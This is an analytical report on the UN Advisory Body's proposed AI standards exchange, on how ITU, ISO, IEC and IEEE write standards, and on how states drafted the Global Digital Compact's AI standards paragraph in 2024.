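# The UN Advisory Body's AI standards exchange and the Global Digital Compact

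## Who writes AI standards, and how the UN came to discuss them

The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts advising the UN Secretary-General, proposed an AI standards exchange in September 2024. This forum would keep a register of AI standards and definitions, debate them and find the gaps. In the same month, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that calls on standards bodies to collaborate on AI but does not create an exchange. Three organisations that write international standards have since launched a database under the exchange's name. They are the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which is a UN agency, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

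### What a standard is, and how it gains force

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as sending data from a device, defining a term or testing a product. An AI standard might define "machine learning", fix a method for measuring a system's error rate, or list the checks a company should make before it releases a model. Experts usually write standards by consensus, inside an organisation that exists for that purpose. UN texts call such an organisation a "standards development organization". A shorter term is "standards body".

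Companies can normally ignore a standard without breaking any rule, because it is not a law. *The geopolitics of digital standards* (Teleanu, 2021) points out that a standard's importance depends on how widely an industry uses it, and that some published standards never reach the market. Others, such as the QWERTY keyboard, became widely used without any committee.

Voluntary standards can become binding, most simply through a contract. A bank that buys cloud services can require its supplier to meet ISO/IEC 27001, a popular standard for managing information security, and a supplier that falls short is then in breach of contract. A government can do the same when it buys, which excludes non-compliant firms from the tender.

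A standard also becomes mandatory when a national law refers to it as a requirement, and it then counts as a "technical regulation", according to the World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations*, part of its World Development Report 2025. In China some standards are mandatory outright, Teleanu notes, while EU laws sometimes point to a standard as a way for companies to show that they comply, or instruct European standards bodies to write one. Relying on standards keeps technical detail out of the law, but it also leaves some real choices to whoever writes the standard.

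Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members must use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, except where those standards would be ineffective. Locks (2023), in slides on trade policy, includes AI among the products that WTO agreements affect. Countries may deviate from the standards in some cases, for instance for national security or health reasons. But governments and companies generally understand "international standards" here to include those of ITU, ISO and IEC, which is why, in Teleanu's account, so many of them concentrate on these three organisations. A country may therefore have to base its AI regulations on an ISO standard it did not help write.

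### How ITU, ISO, IEC and IEEE make standards

ITU dates from 1865, when European telegraph networks needed common equipment and tariffs, and it joined the UN system in 1949. It has 194 member states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations as members. ITU stresses that it is the only UN agency that admits private-sector members. ITU's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* states that the relevant member state has to approve a company's application.

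ITU's standardisation arm, ITU-T, calls its standards "Recommendations". Experts from the membership draft them in study groups, each covering its own field. A non-state member's rights depend on its category, as ITU's *Membership categories* sets out. "Sector members", mostly companies, can join every study group and share in final decisions. "Associates" can contribute to one group and academic members to all of them, but neither can take part in final decisions.

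Most Recommendations take a fast approval route that ITU introduced in 2001. A study group agrees that a text is mature, and the secretariat posts it for a four-week "last call". If nobody sends a substantive comment, the text is approved. Otherwise, experts revise it and either post it for three more weeks or take it to the next study group meeting. ITU's *Standards approval* puts the average approval time at two months, compared with about four years until the mid-1990s, and says states and sector members have equal opportunities in the process. But companies cannot suspend approval of a disputed text that reaches a meeting, whereas two member states can do so by objecting, according to ITU and ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Guide for ITU-T and ISO/IEC JTC 1 cooperation* (2022).

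Texts that may have regulatory or policy implications go through a slower procedure. ITU consults its member states for at least three months, and 70% of the replies must favour going ahead. The study group must then agree unopposed, so an objection from one state at the meeting is enough to suspend approval. An AI standard that affects policing or privacy could well go through this procedure.

ISO (founded in 1947) and IEC (1906) are non-governmental federations of national standards bodies and committees, one per country, such as the British Standards Institution or Germany's DIN. ISO has 130 full members, 39 correspondent members and 4 subscribers, and only the full members help govern it. Experts from industry, government and universities draft standards in working groups. Each national body can join the committees above these groups as a participant, which must vote, or as an observer,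 which may comment. The World Bank describes this as a "double layer of consensus", first among experts and then among countries.

The main vote comes when ISO circulates a draft to all its members for three months. To pass, the draft needs the support of at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against it. If 60 countries vote, including all 30 of a committee's participating members, the draft needs at least 20 yes votes from those members and fails if 16 or more countries vote no. No single country has a veto. IEC, which covers electrical and electronic technology, shares its procedural directives with ISO.

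The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association that developed in the United States and expanded abroad after the Second World War. Engineers join it as individuals, and companies can join its standards arm. Volunteers draft standards in working groups, and a balloting group of individuals or companies votes on them. Countries have no vote. Teleanu classes IEEE as "quasi-formal", meaning that it works much like the formal bodies but lacks their official recognition.

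The central committee for AI standards is JTC 1, the Joint Technical Committee on information technology run by ISO and IEC. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) provides its secretariat, and ANSI's *ISO/IEC JTC 1 Information Technology* lists 35 participating national bodies and 65 observers. JTC 1 resolved at a plenary in Vladivostok to set up an AI subcommittee, SC 42, and the governing boards of ISO and IEC took up the proposal in November 2017. ISO/IEC JTC 1 records that SC 42 first met in April 2018, with an American chair, Wael William Diab, and ANSI again as secretariat. The subcommittee's work ranges from computational methods and testing to ethical and societal concerns.

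In December 2020 ISO listed 31 participating members, 16 observers and 6 published standards for the subcommittee. ISO now credits it with 59 standards that contribute to the UN's development goals. ITU, IEEE, UNESCO, the OECD and Consumers International all have liaison status in SC 42. Liaison organisations of this class take an active part in the work and can propose new projects, but only national bodies can vote.

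ITU, ISO and IEC have cooperated for decades. In June 1988 leaders of JTC 1 and of ITU-T's predecessor met to organise their overlapping work, and decided to use the flexibility in their existing procedures instead of designing a new framework. By 1996 the two bodies had produced more than 150 joint standards this way, each approving the text under its own rules. In 2001 ITU, ISO and IEC set up the World Standards Cooperation, which does not include IEEE. ITU's *External Cooperation* says the group's purpose is to "strengthen and advance" the three organisations' voluntary, consensus-based systems. The group also coordinates their technical work.

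### The dispute over who should lead

The argument for a UN agency starts with membership, because every state in ITU has its own seat. ITU promotes this breadth, claiming a "rich and diverse network" of experts found nowhere else. The figures for ISO partly support the argument. The World Bank reports that low-income countries take part in 7% of ISO's active technical committees and high-income countries in 84%. Those percentages match the averages in its survey of national bodies, and the medians are lower, at 3 committees for a low-income country and 70 for a high-income one. In ISO's information technology sector, low-income countries make up 1.4% of the countries on the average committee, the smallest share of any sector.

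Critics associate China more than any other state with moving standards work towards governments. In 2020 it proposed that ITU design a new internet protocol, New IP, and Chinese participants also brought ITU-T a proposal on facial recognition in video surveillance. Teleanu reports a concern that China wants a more state-driven standards system. She considers this legitimate, but thinks China could succeed only if others opposed it too little. Wanting more state control is different from wanting a seat for every state. China has also expanded its presence in ISO and IEC, as well as in ITU.

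By contrast, the digital ministers of the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) backed "industry-led, inclusive, multistakeholder approaches" in April 2021 and declared their opposition to government-imposed attempts to reshape the system. G7 leaders repeated the support for industry-led work that June. One argument for this approach is that companies know the technology because they build it, and they supply about 69% of the members of ISO's information technology committees, compared with 9% from government. Teleanu also warns that heavy politicisation could slow the work down and let geopolitical interests outweigh technical merit.

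The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC partly agree with both sides of this divide. Their *Closing the Digital Standards Gap* accepts that poorer countries have too little influence and often adopt standards that others developed. It proposes training and wider participation in the existing bodies, and does not call for the UN to lead.

Both camps somewhat overstate the contrast. Companies take part in approving most ITU standards, and ISO's formal votes are cast by country. The main difference is that governments represent countries at ITU, while national standards bodies represent them at ISO and IEC. In high-income countries, 57% of the delegates these bodies send come from the private sector. Having a seat also doesn't guarantee influence. The median low-income member sent one delegate to ISO committee plenaries in 2024, compared with 58 for the median high-income member. ITU pays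 for fellowships, interpretation and training for developing countries, which it would hardly need to do if formal equality were enough.

The common worry that including more countries will greatly slow standards development seems overstated, at least for ISO. The World Bank found in ISO's records that each additional country on a committee is associated with about three more days of development time. This is only a correlation, but if it were causal, fifty more countries would add about five months to the average of 2.3 years for an information technology standard.

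### The Advisory Body and the Compact up to early 2024

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, came to AI standards through broader digital policy. In 2019 a panel he had convened published a report on digital cooperation, and he responded in 2020 with a "Roadmap for Digital Cooperation", which first suggested an advisory body on AI. He raised the idea again in a policy brief of May 2023, and on 26 October 2023 he convened the Advisory Body for twelve months. The UN selected its 39 members, from 33 countries, out of over 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They came from government, business and civil society but served in a personal capacity, so they could propose things that their governments or employers might not have supported, and no state was committed to their proposals. They delivered an interim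 report in under two months.

At the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020, member states pledged to improve digital cooperation. Guterres built on the pledge in his 2021 report "Our Common Agenda", which proposed a Global Digital Compact with "shared principles for an open, free and secure digital future for all". He suggested that it cover AI regulation, among other topics such as internet access, data and human rights online. He imagined governments, companies and civil society working on the text together, for agreement at a Summit of the Future. In practice, companies and civil society gave their views in consultations, and governments were to negotiate the text.

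The UN ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden began leading the Global Digital Compact process in October 2022, and Zambia's ambassador replaced Rwanda's a year later. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* describes the steps in between: a public consultation that closed in April 2023, eight thematic meetings that spring, and the Secretary-General's brief in May. The brief and the ambassadors' issues paper of September 2023 mentioned standards only in passing. The brief discussed combining existing norms, regulations and standards into a framework for governing AI, and the issues paper listed standards as one possible approach to AI's risks, alongside regulation and "guardrails". Digital Watch's summaries of the two papers mention no new forum for AI standards. The issues paper recorded a wish that the Compact not duplicate existing forums.

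In February 2024 the Swedish and Zambian missions published a list of possible elements for the Compact. The list put AI under the same heading as other emerging technologies, and its section on follow-up again included building on existing mechanisms and avoiding duplication. The missions said the list was not proposed wording, and gave governments and others until 8 March to send written input for a first draft.

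## What the Advisory Body proposed in September 2024, and why

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) on 19 September, a few days before member states adopted the Compact. The AI standards exchange is the third of the report's seven recommendations. The members call the text a "majority consensus", so individual members may not have agreed with every point.

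### Who would take part, and what they would do

Recommendation 3 lists the participants as representatives of national and international standards bodies, technology companies, civil society and a new scientific panel on AI. Governments are not on the list and would take part only indirectly, for instance through a state-run national standards body. The exchange would therefore differ from most UN forums, in which states are the members.

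The participants would keep a register of definitions and of "applicable standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems". Read literally, that phrase doesn't cover every AI standard. It includes a method for testing a model's accuracy, but probably not a format for sending data between AI systems.

They would also debate and evaluate the standards and "the processes for creating them". That wording covers the membership and voting rules of ISO, ITU and the others, so a civil society group could criticise how a standard was made as well as what it contains. The remaining task is to identify where new standards are needed. Existing standards bodies would have to write them, because the exchange would write no standards of its own.

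The exchange would depend on other parts of the same package. The scientific panel, of independent experts serving in a personal capacity, would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities and risks and advise the exchange on technical questions. Governments and others would discuss moral, legal and political questions in a "policy dialogue" held twice a year at the UN. If the exchange were debating a test of whether a hiring system is fair, the panel could advise on whether the test measures what its designers intended, and the policy dialogue would consider how much unequal treatment a society should accept.

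A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support all of this. Its suggested tasks for the first year include helping ITU, ISO/IEC and IEEE set up the exchange, so the standards bodies would do much of the building themselves. The Advisory Body added that the same organisations could, "if appropriately agreed", lead a first AI standards summit, with annual follow-ups to maintain interest. It wanted to involve the OECD, the World Trade Organization, UNESCO, the UN human rights office and other agencies so that the discussion would cover economics, ethics and human rights. The Auditor Online's *2025 international ai standards summit* presents a later event as a response to the call for a summit.

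The thirteen paragraphs that explain the recommendation set no budget, number of seats or rule for taking decisions.

### Why the Advisory Body wanted an exchange

The Advisory Body considered early measures of AI easy to understand but not very scientific. Its examples are the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human, and victories at chess and Go. ITU, ISO, IEC and IEEE then adopted formal AI standards, and by its count there were 3 by 2018, 6 by 2019 and 117 by June 2024. The split below assumes that the chart's stacked bars follow the order of its legend, so it is probable, not certain. It is consistent with ISO's count for its AI subcommittee in December 2020.

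| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | June 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ITU | 10 | 20 | 39 | 71 | 79 |
| ISO and IEC | 6 | 10 | 16 | 22 | 29 |
| IEEE | 0 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 16 | 32 | 58 | 101 | 117 |

By this count, ITU, a UN agency, had already produced about two-thirds of the standards. That share overstates ITU's importance, because the chart counts a standard on managing telecoms networks the same as one that defines the basic vocabulary of AI. Elsewhere in the report, the Advisory Body groups ITU's AI standards under headings such as telecoms operations, network management and smart cities. Growth had also slowed, from 43 new standards in 2023 to 16 in the first half of 2024.

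The totals leave out ISO and IEEE standards still in development. ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* describes a later database from ITU, ISO and IEC that lists more than 870 items. That count includes drafts and related technical publications from many more organisations, so comparing it with the earlier totals doesn't show how much the number of standards has grown.

The Advisory Body was more worried about the standards' content than their number. Committees had mostly written them to answer specific questions, without a common language. Words such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency" had no agreed definitions or ways to measure them, despite recent work by the OECD and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

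The Advisory Body also saw a split between standards for narrow technical purposes and standards meant to carry ethical principles. A technical standard might specify how to calculate a face recognition system's error rate, while an ethical one might call for treating people fairly. A company could fully comply with the error-rate standard and still not know whether it had met the ethical one. Computer scientists and social scientists often interpret the same concept differently, which makes the two kinds of standard harder to combine. The Advisory Body's remedy was the socio-technical standard, which covers a system's effects on people and society as well as its technical specification. It called this approach promising but still "aspirational".

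At the time, there were few agreed standards on AI's energy consumption, and standards bodies did not build human rights considerations into their processes. For the human rights gap, the Advisory Body relied on a report by the UN human rights office and a Human Rights Council resolution.

The economic argument is weaker. Businesses, including small and medium-sized firms in developing countries, told the Advisory Body that fragmented governance and inconsistent standards raised their costs. But the Advisory Body gives no estimate of these costs, and the complaint doesn't separate inconsistent standards from differences in national regulation.

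In the Advisory Body's own survey from August 2024, about 70 experts rated thirteen barriers that make it harder for poorer countries to benefit from AI. Poor technological infrastructure came first, with an average importance of 4.46 out of 5, and a lack of international governance, interoperability or standards came last, with 3.71. That is still a fairly high score, and the experts were rating countries' difficulties, not firms' costs. Even so, inconsistent standards don't look like the main obstacle for these economies.

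### What a register would do for "transparency"

Transparency is a good test of the register because both ISO/IEC and IEEE have published standards that define it. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) sets out general AI vocabulary. The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) restates the concept, describing a system as transparent when stakeholders "receive relevant information about the system", which can include its features, limitations, data and design choices.

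IEEE 7001, from 2021, is more demanding. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, in which transparency means that a stakeholder gets information from an autonomous system or from the people who designed it. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, and in a form meaningful to that stakeholder.

The IEEE standard also makes transparency something an assessor can test. It has a scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A system can score well for one group and badly for another. For the general public, the first requirement is that a system identify itself as a machine at the start of any interaction.

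A bank's chatbot might turn down loan applications without ever telling customers that it is a machine or why it refused them, even though its developer has published the system's features, training data and known limitations. Under the ISO/IEC wording, the bank could fairly argue that the system is transparent, since people can get relevant information about it. That argument fails under IEEE 7001 because customers learn nothing about what caused the decision, and the chatbot would not reach even level 1 for the general public.

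If a register entry put the two definitions side by side, a government drafting rules for public purchasing would see that "the system must be transparent" is too vague, and could ask for a particular IEEE level for end users instead. A committee starting a new standard could reuse a definition instead of inventing another.

The disagreement extends well beyond these two texts. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, compares seven documents, including ISO/IEC 22989, the EU's AI Act and IEEE 7000, a related standard on ethical design. No two had fully compatible ideas of transparency. For example, only ISO/IEC 22989 clearly did not ask that users know they are dealing with AI. This supports the Advisory Body's diagnosis, although the paper attributes some of the variation to the documents' different purposes.

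But a register would not determine which definition people should use. It also would not change either text, because ISO/IEC and IEEE each amend their standards under their own procedures. It is unclear whether the texts should converge, since one is a general vocabulary and the other sets requirements for compliance. Winfield and colleagues doubt that any ethical value can have a universally accepted definition, and offer theirs as a workable one for a single standard. If they are right, the exchange would find it easier to agree on technical terms than on "fairness" or "transparency", the words the Advisory Body complained about.

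A register might not give people the standards themselves, either. The published version of ISO/IEC's taxonomy costs 181 Swiss francs, so a small firm that found it in a free register would still have to pay to read it.

### How much authority the exchange would have

The Advisory Body suggested that the UN system could be "a clearing house for AI standards that would apply globally", though it wrote in the same paragraph that it was not proposing that the UN add to the "proliferation of standards". Six paragraphs later it described a forum for "discussing and agreeing on standards".

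These phrases could describe a modest clearing house or an ambitious one. A modest one would collect and share information, and people from different standards bodies would gradually come to use the same terms. In an ambitious one, the participants would choose which standards should apply worldwide, though they wouldn't write any themselves.

If the exchange endorsed IEEE's definition of transparency over ISO/IEC's, a government could cite that endorsement when arguing at the World Trade Organization about which international standard its regulations should follow. The exchange might gain influence this way without anyone formally granting it power.

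Some of the evidence favours the ambitious reading. In a footnote to the clearing-house proposal, the Advisory Body conceded that the task might seem challenging but was encouraged by progress towards a global minimum tax. That comparison would be odd if the exchange were only a catalogue, since the tax deal required governments to agree on policy. GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI* said the exchange would "develop common definitions and standards". By contrast, ANSI's *UN Releases Proposed Framework for Global AI Governance* (2024) quoted Recommendation 3 in full and raised no objection.

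The modest reading still fits the text better, especially when the text is compared with the Advisory Body's first report, published nine months earlier. *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (December 2023) listed developing and harmonising standards as one of seven functions of international AI governance. The members wrote that the UN could play "a critical role", partly by "developing common socio-technical standards". In a table, they gave 12 to 24 months for setting up a standard-setting function that would work with national standards bodies to build global consensus. They also wanted new measures of AI's electricity and water use, and suggested linking the new national AI safety institutes so that their frameworks would not diverge. They did not yet propose an institution to carry out the standards work.

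The Advisory Body then held two expert sessions on standards on 14 May 2024, as part of a wider consultation. By September it wanted the UN to bring standards bodies together and spread knowledge about socio-technical standards, but no longer wanted it to help develop them. The Advisory Body did not explain the change, though it did report that member states had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation.

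The Advisory Body left room for a larger UN role later, saying that it "does not presently propose" more than a forum. It said safety standards could later serve as a basis for monitoring and verification by "an eventual agency", and listed developing such standards and verifying that states meet their international obligations among the agency's possible functions. It did not recommend creating one, and said that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with enforcement powers. Still, a government or company that fears UN regulation would have a reason to care what the exchange agreed on, because inspectors could one day use a safety test that began as voluntary.

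### Overlap with existing efforts

Under its terms of reference, the Advisory Body was to avoid duplicating existing forums. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, already keeps a searchable catalogue of AI standards, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* reuses the Hub's entry on IEEE 7001. The Hub also holds workshops. By its own record, participants at one workshop proposed another definition of transparency to inform ISO/IEC's work, one that would require information to be "meaningful, faithful, comprehensive, accessible and understandable". Serwano, in *BS EN ISO/IEC 12792*, describes a Hub workshop that brought together a wide range of people to discuss two draft standards, including the transparency taxonomy.

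The Advisory Body replied that the exchange would draw on the Hub and work with it. The UN would add participation by the standards bodies themselves, which could then "converge on common language in key areas". This answer is reasonable for the debates but less convincing for the register, which could simply be a better-funded version of the Hub's catalogue.

The proposed exchange overlaps with the World Standards Cooperation, the partnership of ITU, ISO and IEC. The Advisory Body used the partnership's data for its chart and placed the partnership on a map of existing initiatives, but did not explain how the exchange would relate to it. It came closest to explaining this when it remarked that no global mechanism lets all international standards bodies coordinate with each other. The partnership is not such a mechanism because it does not include IEEE.

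ITU, ISO and IEC could have widened their cooperation without a UN exchange, and ITU's *Standards help unlock trustworthy AI opportunities for all* later invited all standard-setting bodies to work with them. ITU and IEEE already took part in ISO and IEC's AI subcommittee as liaison organisations. The Advisory Body did not explain why these arrangements had failed to produce shared definitions, or why a larger forum would do better.

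The exchange would add most by letting outsiders evaluate standards and how committees make them, because neither the Hub's catalogue nor the partnership of standards bodies provides this. Yet the Advisory Body wanted ITU, ISO/IEC and IEEE to set up the exchange and lead its summits. These organizations would have little reason to invite hard criticism of their own procedures, and the proposal included no independent chair or other safeguard requiring it. They would find a register and an annual summit much easier to accept.

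## How states negotiated the Compact's paragraph on AI standards, April to September 2024

Governments had been negotiating the Compact for more than five months when the Advisory Body published its proposal on 19 September 2024, and their paragraph on AI standards had barely changed since 11 July. The paragraph calls on standards bodies to collaborate. Neither it nor any of the four drafts compared below mentions an exchange.

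### The paragraph, draft by draft

The Swedish and Zambian ambassadors, Anna Karin Eneström and Chola Milambo, led the talks as co-facilitators. They wrote a first text, known as the zero draft. Their first revision drew on spoken and written comments from states and observers, according to IISD (2024), a think tank on sustainable development. The ambassadors scheduled a section-by-section reading of the revised text for 6 and 7 June, with more meetings two weeks later.

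| Text | Paragraph | Who should collaborate | Body named | What they should promote | What the standards should uphold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero draft, 1 April | 49(c) | International and national standard-setting organisations | None | "Harmonization" of AI standards | Safety, reliability, environmental sustainability, gender equality, human rights |
| Revision 1, 15 May | 55 | International, regional and national standard-setting organisations | ITU | "Development and application" of AI standards | Safety, reliability, sustainability, gender equality, human rights |
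| Revision 2, 26 June | 56 | Standards development organisations | World Standards Cooperation, "inter alia" | "Development and application" of interoperable AI standards | Safety, reliability, sustainability, human rights |
| Revision 3, 11 July | 57 | Standards development organisations | None | "Development and adoption" of interoperable AI standards | Safety, reliability, sustainability, human rights |
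| Adopted text, 22 September | 58 | Standards development organisations | None | "Development and adoption" of interoperable AI standards | Safety, reliability, sustainability, human rights |

The zero draft, which Digital Watch has published in full, called for harmonised AI standards. Harmonised standards have the same content, so a company could test a model once and use the result in every market. Interoperable standards can differ, as long as products or results that follow one also work with the others. For instance, two countries could keep separate accuracy tests and agree on how to convert scores between them. Interoperability is easier to achieve than harmonisation and leaves governments more freedom.

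The co-facilitators made similar changes to other paragraphs. The April text also referred to harmonising norms, safety standards and risk management elsewhere in its AI chapter, and in May they changed this wording to "interoperable" too. In July they removed "harmonization" from a paragraph on data governance. The cause was therefore probably a wider reluctance to promise uniform rules, rather than a dispute over AI standards in particular.

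The difference between harmonisation and interoperability matters for the Advisory Body's idea. The Advisory Body wanted standards bodies to converge on common language, which is closer to harmonisation. If interoperability is enough, ISO/IEC and IEEE can both keep their definitions of transparency, and somebody only has to work out how the definitions relate.

The paragraph lost the words "gender equality" in June, but every version kept goal 5, on the same subject, in its closing list of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The Compact's general principles also kept a commitment to gender equality. The deletion did remove an explicit prompt to committees. A group writing a test for hiring software would now have to infer from "human rights" that it should check results for men and women separately.

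In May, "environmental sustainability" became "sustainability", while the goals on energy and responsible consumption stayed. The broader word could also cover economic and social matters, so it refers less directly to AI's electricity use, for which the Advisory Body found few agreed standards.

The May text added regional organisations to the list of standards bodies, which would cover Europe's CEN and CENELEC. The June text replaced the list with "standards development organizations", a term that also fits IEEE. The July text changed "application" to "adoption". In the standards field, "adoption" often means that a national body takes an international standard as its own, but the drafters may have meant only that people should use the standards.

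### ITU's name goes in and comes out

The May draft, also in Digital Watch's collection, called for the other organisations to collaborate "building on work by ITU". Read strictly, this wording would have made ITU's standards the starting point for all of them, including the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. ITU's many standards for telecoms networks would be an odd basis for a standard on fairness, for example.

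Six weeks later, Revision 2 replaced ITU, previously the only organisation mentioned, with the World Standards Cooperation, in which ITU is one of three partners. IEEE could be included only under the words "inter alia". The July text, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), dropped the partnership too.

The record does not show who had the reference to ITU removed, because the drafts do not identify who proposed each change. The United States and its allies had a possible motive, since the G7 had backed industry-led standards in 2021 and ITU is an agency of governments. That does not establish that they were responsible, and any state that works mainly through ISO and IEC would have had the same motive.

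The co-facilitators may also simply have been removing agencies' names. The May draft's paragraph on AI training and capacity mentioned ITU's AI for Good Summit and programmes of UNESCO and the World Health Organization. The June draft replaced these with "existing UN and multistakeholder mechanisms". It still suggested AI for Good as a possible venue for a dialogue on AI governance, but the July draft dropped that suggestion.

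Elsewhere in the Compact, the July draft affirms ITU's "important role" in connecting people to the internet, which the May draft's paragraph on connectivity had not done. Alexander (2024), who sent a later draft to a mailing list of internet governance specialists, thought that draft relied on ITU even more for connectivity. States were apparently comfortable with ITU in its traditional field but less willing to single it out on AI.

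### Parts of an exchange that the talks removed

None of these drafts contained a forum for AI standards, but the April text gave two other new bodies some of the work the Advisory Body later wanted an exchange to do, namely keeping a register of definitions and standards, debating the standards and finding gaps.

The April draft gave the scientific panel on AI the role of supporting the development of "common assessment methodologies, AI definitions and taxonomies". This was fairly close to the register, and arguably more ambitious, since the panel would have helped to write definitions as well as collect them. The May draft kept this role. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) lists its removal among the main changes in June. The June draft instead had the panel help to identify gaps in knowledge, and the July draft cut that role too.

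Under the April text, an annual dialogue on AI governance would also promote standards on AI safety, trust and compatibility with human rights law. It would draw on the AI safety summits that governments had begun to hold, and its experts would come from civil society, universities and companies as well as government. In May the co-facilitators replaced the dialogue with a "contact group" of government experts, who would discuss safety frameworks. The dialogue returned in June without any task on standards.

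By July, the paragraph on standards bodies was the only one in the AI chapter that mentioned standards. If the panel had kept its work on definitions, the Advisory Body could have presented its register in September as a way to carry out something states had already agreed to.

States were more willing to take on this kind of work for data than for AI standards, for which they set up no group and gave no date. In the adopted Compact, they committed to developing common definitions and standards on the use and reuse of data for public benefit by 2030. They also asked a UN commission on science and technology to set up a working group on data governance, open to companies and civil society, and encouraged the group to report to the General Assembly by the session that began in September 2026. These data commitments make it hard to argue that states objected in principle to a UN forum that discusses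 definitions.

### The broken silence of July

On Friday 12 July the co-facilitators sent Revision 3 to governments under a silence procedure, meaning the text would count as agreed unless a state objected before 3 p.m. New York time on Tuesday 16 July. DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024) traces the practice to the pandemic and describes it as a way to speed up the approval of UN documents. The procedure also puts the burden on the objector, because a government that merely dislikes a sentence has to decide whether to hold up the text over it.

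Many states objected. Within an hour of the deadline, Disspain (2024), in *Blog on the GDC and Internet governance*, listed objections from the G77 group of developing countries, India, Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Commission, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand acting together, "and others". *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024), by DENIC, which runs Germany's .de internet domain, counts more than ten objecting states. It adds that Western governments' concerns included the chapters on AI, data governance and follow-up, which planned new institutions and processes.

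Disspain's list of those that broke silence doesn't establish where any of them stood on AI standards. The draft had more than seventy paragraphs, and breaking silence shows only that a government disliked something in it. The United States and Russia are both on the list, though CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China for Now* describes them as opponents over how far states should control the internet. The G77 usually negotiates together with China, but the list doesn't mention China separately, so China's own view is even less clear from it.

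Objections reopened only the disputed passages. Veni Markovski of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, reported five of them the next day. They concerned the Internet Governance Forum, internet shutdowns and the role of earlier UN summits on the information society, and none was about AI. But Markovski was reporting on the texts that ICANN follows, so paragraph 57 could also have been in dispute. DENIC's account of Western concerns about the AI chapter does not rule this out either.

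Outsiders could see little of this. Global Radar's *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024) calls the decision to use the silence procedure diplomatically unwise and notes that Revision 3 became known through a leak. On 19 July, civil society groups complained in ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) that Revision 3, unlike the earlier drafts, was not public. The UN later listed it on its Compact page. The co-facilitators had deleted the mention of the World Standards Cooperation in this draft, so anyone who relied on published texts would have learned of the deletion after the deadline for objections.

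From July, only member states took part in the negotiations, though ISO, IEC and the companies that supply many of their experts could still lobby governments. At an open consultation on 22 August, speakers had two minutes each. DNSRF found the format better suited to stating a position than to debate.

Revision 4 followed on 27 August, again under the silence procedure, with a deadline of 29 August. An unofficial copy was circulating by the 28th. Alexander observed that the AI panel and the annual dialogue were still in the text. DNSRF found that the new draft replaced the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality for internet shutdowns with a weaker reference to national and international law. The paragraph on AI standards, however, kept the words "human rights" to the end of the negotiations.

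### Settled before the Advisory Body reported

States adopted the Compact on 22 September as an annex to the Pact for the Future. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) describes a last-minute attempt by Russia and several co-sponsors to derail the Pact by submitting an amendment at the opening of the summit. The attempt failed. CEPA reports that Russia and Argentina then dissociated themselves from the Compact, which a state can do without forcing a vote.

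The paragraph on AI standards barely changed between July and adoption, so any government that reopened it over the summer gained almost nothing. The only changes were its renumbering from 57 to 58, the removal of a stray comma, the replacement of "AI" with "artificial intelligence", and the addition of goal 3, on health, to the list of development goals.

The July draft came out exactly ten weeks before the Advisory Body's final report, so these drafts don't show that states considered the exchange and rejected it. The Advisory Body was still consulting experts on standards on 14 May, the day before Revision 1 came out. When it published a concrete proposal, states had three days left and a text that had already been through one failed silence procedure.

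The Advisory Body's interim report of December 2023 had already suggested a UN role in developing standards, so timing doesn't fully excuse the co-facilitators for leaving such a role out of the zero draft. They called on outside organisations instead, and that basic choice remained in every later draft.

### What became of the other proposals

Several of the Advisory Body's other proposals did better than the standards exchange, though states scaled back most of them during the talks. All of them were in the Compact's zero draft, months before the Advisory Body published its final report.

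| Proposal | Zero draft, April | Adopted text, September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific panel | States commit to establish it, with a report every six months | States commit to establish it, with no timetable for reports (paragraph 56) |
| Dialogue on AI governance | States commit to hold it every year | States commit to start it, alongside existing UN meetings (paragraph 56) |
| Fund for AI | States ask the Secretary-General to set it up, with a target of $100 million | States ask him for voluntary financing options (paragraph 63) |
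| Coordinating office | States recommend that the General Assembly create it | States ask the Secretary-General for a proposal (paragraph 72) |
| AI standards | States call on standards bodies to promote harmonisation | States call on standards bodies to promote interoperable standards (paragraph 58) |

States took on three different degrees of obligation. They committed themselves to the panel and the dialogue, and gave the president of the General Assembly the job of appointing two diplomats to work out the details. For the fund and the office, they committed only to consider what the Secretary-General proposed. On standards, they asked other organisations to act, with no money, deadline or duty to report attached.

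The office also differs somewhat from the one the Advisory Body wanted. The Compact's version covers digital technology as a whole and builds on the existing office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy, whereas the Advisory Body wanted a small office for AI. In June, Revision 2 committed states to establishing an office, but in July they weakened this to a request for a proposal.

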